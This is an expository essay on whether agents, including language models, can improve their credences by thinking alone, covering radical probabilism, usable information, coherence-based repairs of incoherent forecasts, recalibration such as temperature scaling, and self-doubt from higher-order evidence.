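The same rule applies to a rough calculation. Suppose a quick heuristic makes an agent 95% confident that a large number is prime. The agent thinks a program has a 90% chance of working if the number is prime and a 20% chance if it isn't. Its credence that the program will work becomes 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.87.

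Jeffrey also allowed changes in credence that follow no rule the agent could have stated beforehand. The usual objection is the Dutch book described earlier, but it works only if the bookmaker knows in advance that the agent's credence will rise, so it doesn't apply when neither side can foresee the change. A defender of strict conditionalization might reply that a computer follows a fixed program, so its changes are always predictable. Demski answers that only someone who has already run the computation can predict them.

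Radical probabilism still limits how credences may change. An agent's current credence must equal the credence it expects to have later, which is called the martingale property, because a bookmaker could profit from any difference. The philosopher Brian Skyrms built a version of the theory on coherence over time and derived a stronger condition, that an agent's credence in a claim, given that its later credence will be x, must be x. Demski thinks this is slightly too strong and prefers the weaker form of self-trust in logical induction.

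The agent extends this trust only to processes it regards as good reasoning. Demski's radical probabilist would refuse a psychedelic pill that altered its beliefs, even though it would hold the new beliefs afterwards. Jeffrey's theory includes little about which processes deserve trust or what causes beliefs to change. Logical induction gives a detailed account of what causes the changes, but it is impractical.

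### Preferring an answer one has not yet computed

In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski examines somebody who accepts that others may know more than he does, but believes he can't gain any of their knowledge by thinking. He might do better if he could become a well-informed friend, but he can't. He can run a computation, though, so an agent unsure whether 10,403 is prime can prefer a factoring program's answer to its own credence. The agent needs only a description of the program and a reason to trust it.

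The Brier score shows how much the agent can expect to gain. Let p be its credence now and p′ its credence after the computation. If it trusts p′, it expects a score of p′(1 − p′) once it has that credence. Since the average of p′ is p, the score it expects today is

E[p′(1 − p′)] = p(1 − p) − Var(p′)

The expected score therefore improves by the variance of the later credence. An agent that starts at 0.11 expects a score of 0.099 if it leaves its credence alone. If it plans to test for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7, it expects 0.057. The four tests improve the score on average, although they made it worse for 8,051.

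The agent from the previous section that moved its credence up or down by 0.1 on a coin toss also satisfied the martingale property, but it expected its score to worsen by 0.01, the variance of the change. The two agents differ in self-trust. Before it divides 8,051 by 3, the agent testing that number agrees that 0.33 will be the right credence if the number passes. The coin-tossing agent has no reason to think that its credence after the toss will be the right one.

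### Usable information

By the data-processing inequality, nothing an agent computes from its data can carry more information about the world than the data did. The agent can still learn from a computation, because the information measured here includes information that the agent may be unable to extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes the agent's limits into account. Let V be the set of prediction methods the agent can use. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average logarithmic score that any method in V can achieve when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without X. The usable information is the difference:

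I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, this equals ordinary mutual information. If V is more limited, processing the data can increase the usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the original text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with the message's subject. For a human reader, the encrypted version has almost no usable information until somebody decrypts it.

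An agent asked whether a random number near 8,000 is prime starts with about 0.50 bits of uncertainty. The number determines the answer, so the mutual information between them is also about 0.50 bits. An agent that can use only the last digit gets about 0.16 bits. If a program then appends a 1 to every prime and a 0 to every other number, the same agent can get all 0.50 bits from the last digit, although the mutual information is unchanged.

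Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. More precisely, usable information doesn't obey the inequality, which is a theorem about mutual information and still holds for it. If X is independent of Y, X contains no usable information about Y, and processing X alone can't create any. For example, thinking longer can't help someone predict a coin toss if they know nothing that bears on the result.

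Usable information is an average, so an input that helps on average can still mislead an agent in a particular case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the corresponding measure for a single case can be negative, which means the model would have predicted better without the input. The tests for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7 were misleading in this way because they raised the credence that 8,051, a composite number, was prime.

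### Is the result of a computation evidence?

A defender of conditionalization can reply that the agent did receive evidence. It learned that dividing by 7 leaves a remainder, then that dividing by 83 doesn't, and it conditionalized on each result, using the arithmetic in the table above. If the result of a computation is evidence, nobody in these examples has changed a credence without evidence.

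The reply has much in its favour. An agent about to run a program doesn't know what the program will print, and it can assign probabilities to the possible outputs as it would to the results of an experiment. In logical induction, the reasoner receives a stream of theorems, much as it might receive observations in another theory. If new evidence is defined as information from outside the agent, an agent that does a division on a calculator even gets new evidence, although it would not if it did the same division in its head.

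But the reply no longer describes an ideal reasoner. To treat "7 leaves a remainder" as something it learns, the agent must first give some probability to 7 dividing 8,051 exactly. This is impossible, so under the laws of probability its probability is zero. The agent can conditionalize here only because its credences were not fully coherent to begin with.

Demski adds in *Radical Probabilism* that thinking longer doesn't always mean conditionalizing on the output of a computation. Someone who saw a convincing proof of a result they had thought impossible might not know what to believe, and would have to think it over. They couldn't simply conditionalize, because they had no credence prepared for that case.

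We can describe such a change afterwards as a response to evidence. Moving from 0.6 to 0.8 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, as would evidence that is 2.7 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Demski calls this virtual evidence, and shows that we can describe any change this way unless it raises a credence from zero. But the description fits a change caused by drunkenness as well as one caused by long division, so it can't explain why the division deserves trust.

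The dispute is partly about what counts as evidence. If computation counts, "no correction without evidence" is true but doesn't rule out correction by thinking. If it doesn't count, the principle is false for any agent with limited computing power. On either reading, an agent can correct a wrong belief about 8,051 just by thinking, but it can't learn how an unseen coin landed that way.

### What remains of the question

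How much an agent can learn by thinking longer depends on how much of the answer its information already settles. For most practical questions, it settles only part. Whether a program will crash, for example, may depend partly on the code, which the agent has, and partly on a setting on a server it has never seen. More thinking can remove errors about the code, but if the code runs equally well under either setting, the agent can't infer from it which one the server uses.

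How much the agent learns by thinking longer also depends on how accurately it thinks. The examples so far assumed that every division was correct. Suppose instead that the agent gets one in ten wrong, whatever the right answer is. If its test for 7 seems to show that 7 divides the number, its credence that the number is prime should fall from 0.42 to about 0.19. An agent unaware of its own error rate would drop to 0 and might never recheck the number. If it makes the same mistake whenever it repeats the division, the repetition will seem to confirm the wrong result.

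Under this theory, then, experiments have to determine whether each of a language model's operations computes something that bears on the answer, as a reliable check does, or only changes the model's confidence. Reconciling conflicting credences is also a computation, and an agent can do it without knowing which credence is wrong.

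## Does making beliefs agree with one another make them truer?

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it won't. These credences are incoherent, because they should sum to 1. A theorem about scoring rules implies that the agent can make them coherent, without seeing a weather report, in a way that brings the two credences, taken together, closer to the truth whether or not it rains.

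### The accuracy-dominance theorem

In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better in every possible outcome. They also proved that if a set is coherent, no other set scores at least as well in every outcome. Both results hold for every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had studied the squared-error version of the theorem in the 1970s, and in 1998 James Joyce used a more general version to argue that credences ought to obey the laws of probability.

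The table below applies this to the rain example. Each figure is the sum of the two credences' squared errors, which is twice the Brier score.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Moving from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the error by 0.02 in either case. To see why, plot the credence in rain along the horizontal axis and the credence in no rain along the vertical axis. The agent starts at the point (0.7, 0.5). The perfect credences are (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between those two corners. The nearest point on the line is (0.6, 0.4), and the shortest path to it meets the line at a right angle. The old point, the new point and either corner therefore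 form a right-angled triangle, and by Pythagoras' theorem

(distance from old credences to truth)² = (distance from new credences to truth)² + (distance moved)²

The summed squared error is the squared distance to the truth, so it falls by at least the squared distance moved, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

With more claims, the coherent sets of credences fill a shape whose corners are the possible outcomes, and moving to the nearest coherent set reduces the squared error by at least the squared distance moved. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.95 in heavy rain but only 0.55 in any rain, numbers that Predd and colleagues use for a similar case. The nearest coherent credences are 0.75 for both. Moving to them reduces the squared error by 0.08 if it rains heavily or stays dry, and by 0.48 if it rains lightly.

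The guaranteed gain is a square, so it shrinks quickly as the incoherence gets smaller. Correcting two credences that sum to 1.02 instead of 1 gives a guaranteed gain of 0.0002. An agent that is 90% sure of rain and 10% sure of no rain has an error of 1.62 if the day stays dry, but its credences are already coherent, so the theorem guarantees no gain.

The guarantee also covers only the total error. If it rains, moving the credence in rain from 0.7 to 0.6 raises its squared error from 0.09 to 0.16. The total still falls because the error of the other credence drops from 0.25 to 0.16. An agent that needs only one of the two answers may therefore end up with a less accurate answer.

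Finally, the argument assumes that the agent's credences don't affect the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a mind reader who controls whether some claim is true. If the agent's credences are 0.8 in the claim and 0.1 in its negation, the mind reader makes the claim true, and the agent's error is 0.05. For any other credences, the mind reader makes the claim false if the agent leans toward it and true otherwise. An agent that repairs its credences to 0.85 and 0.15 therefore has an error of about 1.45.

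### Which belief should the agent give up?

The agent in the rain example could also become coherent by changing only one credence. If it trusts its 0.7 credence in rain, it can lower its credence in no rain to 0.3. If it trusts its 0.5 credence in no rain, it can lower its credence in rain to 0.5. The last two rows of the table show that each repair is more accurate than the original credences in one kind of weather and less accurate in the other. Under squared error, a repair is more accurate in both only if it sets the credence in rain between about 0.59 and 0.61, with the matching credence in no rain. The theorem's guarantee of improvement therefore covers only repairs that split the difference almost equally, whatever reasons the agent had for each credence.

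Sometimes the agent has good reason not to split the difference. The philosophers Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised this objection in 2012, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a biased coin. An agent knows that the coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and its credence in heads is 0.7, but its credence in tails is 0.6. Every change that is sure to lower its squared error moves its credence in heads away from 0.7, even though that was the only credence its evidence supported.

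Given the known chance, the agent's expected error is 0.51 if it changes nothing, 0.465 if it moves to the nearest coherent credences (0.55 and 0.45), and 0.42 if it keeps 0.7 for heads and lowers tails to 0.3. The last repair is the best on average, although it does worse than no repair when the coin lands tails. Joyce and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew have both defended the accuracy argument against this objection. By these figures, though, an agent trying to correct its errors should keep the credence with better support, and it can't tell which one that is from the conflict alone.

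The repair also depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the nearest coherent credences in the rain example are about 0.604 and 0.396, hardly different from before. But the philosopher Aaron Bronfman pointed out that a repair sure to help under one rule can risk a very bad score under another.

### Do coherent language models forecast better?

Language models' probability judgments are often incoherent. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked models for probabilities that should satisfy simple identities, and found systematic deviations like those found in people. When they asked about the same event repeatedly, the variability of the answers rose and then fell as the average judgment increased, as it does in people. They suggest that both patterns could arise if models judge probability by something like drawing samples,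 as people do according to one psychological theory.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, examined whether incoherence is correlated with inaccuracy. They used questions about real events that came after the models' training data ended, some from prediction markets and others that they generated from news articles. From these they built groups of logically related questions for ten checks. One check compares the forecast for an event with the forecast for its negation, and another compares P(A) × P(B | A) with P(A and B). They asked the model each question separately.

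They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A forecaster failed a check if its violation was at least as bad as giving the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110% chance of winning the US presidency. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on more than half the pairs.

Forecasters with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores. With all ten checks combined, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the set of questions and the measure of violation. The check on conditional probabilities was the most informative, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.92. The negation check was much less reliable. Its correlation was about 0.6 on the market questions but negative on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues note that these figures compare only a small number of forecasters,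 and that a stronger model may be both more coherent and more accurate. The correlations therefore don't show that making a given model more coherent would make it more accurate.

To find out, Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that adjusts an existing model's forecasts. Given a question, it generates related questions, gets the model's forecast for each, and calculates the coherent forecasts that a trader would use to win the guaranteed profit. It then returns the one for the original question. The program can also repeat the procedure on its own output, and they ran up to four rounds with GPT-4o-mini.

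The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, especially negation, and more rounds of repair helped further. But they did not reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on the other checks. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes both the negation and paraphrase checks, even though its answers carry no information about the questions. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency might learn to score well with similarly uninformative answers.

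This result is consistent with the theorem. The theorem guarantees a lower total error for the whole group of questions, but ArbitrageForecaster returns an answer to only one of them. It also repairs each question separately, so the group may remain incoherent. If a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, the repair averages each forecast with the one for its paraphrase. The first two forecasts become about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree.

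Any benefit was also likely to be small. For a question and its negation, the repair roughly averages the direct forecast with the one implied by the answer to the opposite question. If the two are equally accurate on average, averaging them improves the expected Brier score by a quarter of the squared gap between them. At a gap of 0.1, the threshold for failing the check, the improvement is only 0.0025. If the direct forecast was more accurate, the repair may make it worse.

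### Two routes to the same probability

The models in that study are now two years old. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran a similar test on seven recent models. Each of his questions had an exact correct probability, so he could measure more precisely which of two conflicting answers was wrong.

One of his items concerns whether a textile plant will close. The model reads reports from several newspapers, together with their track records, and gives a probability that the plant will close. In separate calls it also estimates whether one newspaper, the Gazette, is careful or careless, and how likely the closure is in each case. The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258, and the correct probability of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure should therefore be

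0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash compared each model's direct answer with the figure calculated this way from its other answers. The average gap was only 1.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but it was larger for the other five models. Models that reasoned longer were no more coherent, and neither were longer answers to the same question.

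Some of the incoherence came from how the question was worded. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 had the same average gap. When Potash reworded the question, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging over several wordings would reduce them. Many of Gemini's gaps stayed on one side of zero, so averaging would not remove them.

In every model, larger gaps were correlated with larger errors in the direct answer (correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). This is partly arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Even so, an agent can use the gap to spot doubtful answers without knowing the correct ones.

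Disagreement between the direct answer and the calculated figure gives the agent much less help in choosing between them. Across all the questions, the calculated figure was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Where the gap was large, it was closer in 64% of cases for Gemini, but in only 38% for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. These large-gap percentages are rough because they come from only 16 to 32 cases per model. If they hold up, trusting the calculated figure when the gap is large would help Gemini but harm Haiku. Discovering this required the correct answers, so an agent without an external signal would not know which rule to follow.

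One error shows how well reconciliation can work when an agent knows the relevant probabilities. Potash gave the models a table of batteries from an older and a newer production line, some of which technicians had charged slowly and others fast. He asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which was the share of the slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity. This didn't account for slow charging being more common on one line than on the other. The correct answer was 0.605. DeepSeek had correctly given every probability needed for the calculation, so recalculating from its own answers would have corrected the mistake without new evidence.

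### Finding labels that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) applies coherence to a whole set of questions at once. Its method, internal coherence maximization, looks for answers, or labels, that the model can predict from one another and that don't conflict. This kind of coherence differs from obeying the laws of probability, though both rule out contradictions.

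The version for large datasets works as follows.

1. The pretrained model labels every question, and the program changes any labels that contradict one another.
2. The program divides the questions into several groups and keeps logically related questions together.
3. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the other groups, and the copy relabels the group. The program again removes contradictions.
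4. It merges the new labels, trains the model on them, and starts again from step 2.

Nobody gives the method any correct answers. It keeps a label if a model trained on the other labels would also have chosen it. It also removes contradictions, because some useless sets of labels are easy to predict. For instance, if every statement were labelled true, a model could easily predict each label from the others, but the labels would contradict each other if the set included both a statement and its negation.

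*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical study of such methods, reports that internal coherence maximization has matched the performance of training on correct labels, a much stronger result than ArbitrageForecaster's. One plausible reason is that ArbitrageForecaster adjusts a few forecasts until they satisfy an equation, whereas internal coherence maximization compares each answer with many others. Those comparisons may draw on knowledge the model has but doesn't apply to every question.

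The same study calls the process semi-supervised if one counts all of training, because the pretrained model has already learned from a great deal of human text. It measures coherence by the probability the pretrained model assigns to the full set of answers, and proves that self-improvement succeeds when the model's initial probabilities closely approximate the process that generated the data. The proof gives no assurance when the approximation is poor. For example, if a model has absorbed a popular misconception along with everything that usually accompanies it, the wrong answers may predict one another as well as the right ones would.

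### A coherent set of beliefs can be entirely false

Coherentism is the philosophical theory that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the believer's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two standard objections. The isolation objection is that coherence concerns only how beliefs relate to one another, so it gives no reason to think that they match the outside world. The alternative-systems objection is that for any coherent set of beliefs there could be an equally coherent set that contradicts it, so at least one of the two must contain a false belief.

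Coherence here usually means mutual support. In the philosopher C. I. Lewis's version, a set of claims is coherent if each is more probable given the others. For example, "John was at the scene of the robbery", "John owns the type of gun the robber used" and "John deposited a large sum the next day" support one another, although none follows logically from the other two.

Lewis compared such beliefs to witnesses who independently tell the same story. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.1, and each witness is twice as likely to report it when it is true as when it is false. Each report doubles the odds, so the probability rises to about 0.18 after one report, 0.31 after two and 0.99 after ten. But if the witnesses are equally likely to report the claim whether or not it is true, the probability stays at 0.1 however many of them agree. The philosopher Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985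 that agreement among independent witnesses could justify belief even if no single report did. Michael Huemer in 1997 and Erik Olsson in 2002 proved that this is impossible on the standard definitions.

It is doubtful that agreement among a language model's beliefs even strengthens the case for them, because the calculation assumes that the witnesses are independent. A model's beliefs all come from the same network and training, so they can share an error.

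Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal, even when the witnesses are independent and each is somewhat credible. They constructed two sets of three claims such that one set is more likely to be true if the witnesses are fairly unreliable, and the other if they are more reliable. A measure based only on the content of the claims ranks the two sets in the same order in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

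Olsson reached a similar conclusion in 2005 using two witnesses who make the same claim. One popular measure, proposed by Tomoji Shogenji, treats agreement on an improbable claim as more coherent, because it is more striking. Two agreeing reports score 10 on this measure if the claim has a prior probability of 0.1, but only 2 if the prior is 0.5. Yet with the witnesses described above, the claim ends up with a probability of 0.31 after the more coherent pair of reports and 0.8 after the less coherent pair. Olsson proved that such a counterexample exists for any measure that depends on the probabilities assigned.

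Coherentists have several replies. Huemer, who changed his mind about his own proof, argues that the standard definitions of independence and of an unsupported report are wrong. He shows that under other definitions, agreement among unsupported reports can justify belief, though not that it must. Others dispute what "other things being equal" should hold fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if enough is held fixed, the link between coherence and truth holds by definition. Many coherentists also give a special role to beliefs close to experience. This answers the isolation objection, but they must then accept that coherence needs some input from outside.

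Another reply is that the proofs are correct but leave room for a weaker link. In computer simulations, Staffan Angere found that for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent of two sets is usually also the more probable. This is compatible with the proofs, because an impossibility proof needs only one exception. Olsson himself grants that signs of incoherence are often a good reason to consider revising one's beliefs. Potash's finding that larger gaps go with larger errors supports this for language models.

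## Can an agent repair its own over- or underconfidence?

An agent can make all its credences consistent with one another and still be too sure of nearly everything. Recalibration repairs this by rescaling every credence with the same rule.

### A map from stated to corrected confidence

The rule maps the confidence an agent states to the confidence it should have stated. For the model described earlier, which was right 70% of the time when it claimed 90% confidence, the rule changes 90% to 70%. It might change 60% to 55% and leave 50% unchanged.

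Temperature scaling is a simple map of this kind. Before a network turns its raw scores for the candidate answers into probabilities, the method divides every score by a single number T, the temperature. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and then dividing by the total:

new p_i = p_i^(1/T) / (p_1^(1/T) + … + p_k^(1/T))

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes these to 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The most probable answer stays the same at any temperature above zero, so accuracy can't change. On yes-no questions, temperature scaling also keeps the questions in the same order of confidence, so the model gets no better at telling which of its answers are wrong.

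The new confidence can still change what the agent does. Ghosh and colleagues' scoring gives one point for a right answer and deducts two for a wrong one. An agent that claims 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time will answer and lose 0.2 points per question on average. Once it has recalibrated to 60%, it skips the questions and loses nothing.

To choose T, developers need questions with known answers that they kept out of training. They pick the temperature that gives the best average logarithmic score on those questions. Suppose a model claims 90% confidence on every yes-no question. If it got 75% right, the best temperature is 2, which lowers its confidence. If it got 90% right, the best temperature is 1, which changes nothing, and if it got 95% right, the best is about 0.75, which raises its confidence. Guo and colleagues popularised the method in 2017, after finding that the neural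 networks of the time were often badly calibrated and that a single temperature corrected many of them well. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, describes this kind of calibration as a property imposed on the model from outside.

### Why credences alone can't supply the map

Suppose an agent assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 claims. In one world 80 of the claims are true, and in another 60 are. The table shows the agent's Brier score in each world if it keeps that confidence and if it lowers it.

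| Stated confidence | Score if 80 are true | Score if 60 are true |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 70% | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Lowering every report from 80% to 60% helps in the second world and hurts in the first. As in the algebra for a single credence, an agent that reports r for every claim when a share t of them is true scores t(1 − t) + (t − r)², so this change helps exactly when fewer than 70 of the claims are true.

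The agent's internal state is the same in both worlds, so any procedure that uses only that state gives the same result in both. It can't lower the agent's confidence in one world while leaving it unchanged in the other.

If the agent thinks the two worlds are equally likely, its credence in each claim should have been 70% to begin with. A coherent agent at 80% that gives some probability to a world in which only 60 claims are true must also give some to a world in which more than 80 are true. If it thinks 60 and 100 true claims are equally likely, it expects a worse score from cutting to 60% (0.20) than from staying at 80% (0.16).

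Logic alone sometimes determines how many claims in a set are true. For example, given 100 claims and their 100 negations, exactly half of the 200 are true. An agent that gives 80% to each claim and 40% to each negation averages 60%, so it can tell that its credences are ten points too high on average without learning which ones are true. Moving to the nearest coherent credences, 70% and 30%, removes this excess. But the agent still can't tell from its credences whether 70% of the claims are true.

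### How far off are language models?

Real models differ from one another much as the two worlds do. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three students' handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The models had to match the answers to a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, and say how confident they were in each match. Random guessing would get a third of the matches right.

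| Model | Average stated confidence | Matches right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% |

Gemini and DeepSeek stated almost the same confidence, but Gemini was right more than three times as often. To match their own accuracy, Gemini would have had to lower its confidence by about 11 points and DeepSeek by 65, while Claude would have had to raise its confidence by 27. For five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher on the wrong answers. Rescaling could have made those models' average confidence equal their accuracy, but their confidence still wouldn't have been useful for identifying which matches were wrong.

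This is a severe test, but it used only three texts, and the youngest writer gave the most formal answer, contrary to stereotype. Lee presents the study as evidence of a mechanism and does not estimate how common the problem is.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 frontier models on a wider range of tasks. Their 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions cover spatial reasoning, high-precision mathematics, word lookup and things nobody could know. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy also had worse Brier scores than a guesser who picks at random and states the true chance of being right. With four options, such a guesser would state 25% and score about 0.19. A model that claims certainty on every question and gets 60% right scores 0.40.

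Stated confidence is sometimes more informative than this. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong positive relation between confidence and accuracy, although the amount of overconfidence varied between question sets. The relation was stronger in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Their estimates were also finer-grained, with 61.1% being multiples of 5%, compared with 91.4% for ordinary chat models.

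That comparison doesn't show that longer reasoning improves calibration, because the two groups of models also differ in how developers trained them. A better test would vary the length of reasoning within one model. Sharma and Chopra (2025) come closer to this in *Think Just Enough*, though they measured token probabilities rather than stated confidence. Their measure, entropy, is low when a model puts most of its probability on one next token and high when it spreads that probability over many. They let Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model, refine its answers to graduate-level science questions over four steps. Its entropy fell by similar amounts whether the answer was right or wrong, so the model became surer of its mistakes too. In the reasoning models they tested, entropy was clearly lower on right answers than on wrong ones after the first step. Thinking longer may therefore do little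 for calibration in a model that can't already tell its good answers from its bad ones, but this evidence comes from one chat model on one set of questions.

The overconfidence may come from learning from text. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, a model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. The method of training may add to the problem. Lee cites Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that training that rewards good answers produces overconfidence, while training on example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence.

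### Learning from a track record

An agent may already have enough information to tell whether it is over- or underconfident. If it remembers 100 earlier claims that it held with 80% confidence, and that 60 of them proved true, it has good reason to lower its confidence today. The outcomes were new evidence when they arrived, but the agent needs no further evidence now. Sampling error on 100 outcomes is about ten percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish 60% from 80%. With ten outcomes it is about 30 points, so six correct claims out of ten would be only weak evidence of overconfidence.

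Without such a record, an agent may still know something about agents like itself. In *Second Guessing* (2009), the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush imagines a murder witness who is 95% sure that John did it. The witness then learns that psychologists have found that confident eyewitnesses are often wrong. This seems to be a reason for doubt, even though it isn't evidence about John.

Roush's rule for such cases is to change one's confidence to match one's believed reliability. Let n be the agent's credence in a claim q, and let z be the objective probability that q is true when the agent has credence n in it. Writing PR for objective probability, the rule is

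P_new(q) = P_old(q | P_old(q) = n and PR(q | P_old(q) = n) = z) = z

Suppose the witness concludes that she is right about 70% of the identifications she makes with 95% confidence. Since she is 95% confident in this one, it follows that the objective probability of John's guilt is 70%. Under David Lewis's Principal Principle, a credence should equal what one takes the objective probability to be, so her new credence is 70%. If she had learned that such witnesses were underconfident, the same rule would have raised her credence.

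The witness may be unsure how reliable she is. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush, 2017) extends the rule to this case with Jeffrey's method for uncertain evidence. If the witness thinks there is a 60% chance that she is 70% reliable and a 40% chance that she is 95% reliable, her new credence is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.80.

After moving to 70%, the witness can ask how reliable she is at 70%, and so on, possibly without end. Roush answers that each round raises a new question and needs new evidence. To correct herself a second time, the witness would need a record of cases in which she started at 95% and then moved to 70%. Each further round needs a record of a still narrower set of cases, and Roush suspects that the evidence often runs out after the first step.

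The rule works only as well as the agent estimates its own reliability. A language model might know from its training data that language models tend to be overconfident, but findings about models in general, or about last year's models, may not apply to it. If Claude Fable 5 had lowered its confidence because of such findings in Lee's experiment, its confidence would have moved further from its actual accuracy.

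### Can one coherently doubt one's own judgment?

The philosophers Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that some kinds of self-doubt are incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives a mild example. Suppose an agent knows for certain that its credence in q is above 0.99, but also gives more than a 5% chance to being this confident and wrong. Then its credence that q is false must be above 0.05, so its credence in q must be below 0.95, which contradicts its being above 0.99.

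Roush avoids it by treating unreliability as an objective probability, which the laws of probability don't require to equal the agent's credence. The agent must also be slightly unsure what its own credence is. Roush doesn't consider this a drawback, since what somebody believes is a fact about the world like any other. For language models, whose measures of confidence often give different results, some such uncertainty seems unavoidable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, Roush's approach also avoids Dawid's result that a coherent forecaster must not revise in response to a poor track record.

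*Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) describes a case in which coherence breaks down anyway. In its cases, higher-order evidence is evidence that one's own thinking has gone wrong. Christensen imagines being asked what follows if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He correctly becomes extremely confident that Ferdinand is not a bull. Then he learns that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, even though they feel normal.

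Given those figures, the chance that he got the answer right is about 20%. But the answer follows logically from the premises, and the laws of probability require full confidence that it does, so he breaks those laws if he heeds the warning. Christensen thinks he should heed it anyway, and that even an agent with perfect logical insight should heed such a warning if it received one. In Christensen's view, an agent can be rational and still fall short of an ideal of rationality.

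Such a warning also gives only the person it concerns a reason to doubt the answer. A friend who solved the same puzzle without the coffee has no such reason, even if she knows about Christensen's drug. This suggests that the warning is evidence about whether the thinker is entitled to rely on his reasoning, not about the puzzle's answer.

### Should self-doubt override good reasoning?

A pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control tells her that, at her altitude, lack of oxygen makes pilots' calculations no more reliable than a coin toss. In *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, Schoenfield (2015) considers a cocky pilot who replies that her calculation shows she has enough fuel, so this must be one of the times she got it right. To block this reply, those who favour self-correction add a principle called Independence, which requires the pilot to estimate her reliability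 without relying on the reasoning in question.

One objection to Independence is that it makes good reasoning count for no more than bad reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz in which Anton and Ana have the same evidence. Anton correctly concludes that q is true, and Ana wrongly concludes that it is false. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. If they match their confidence to this figure, each ends up 60% confident in their own conclusion, and Ana counts as just as rational as Anton despite her mistake. Schoenfield objects that this makes rationality too easy, since in a wide range of cases it requires only that an agent's confidence match its expected reliability.

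Sliwa and Horowitz propose that Anton and Ana should both be 60% confident in the conclusion the evidence supports, which is Anton's. But Ana can't follow this advice, because she has misread the evidence and doesn't know it. An agent trying to correct itself can apply the discount only to its own conclusion, so it keeps any mistake it has made.

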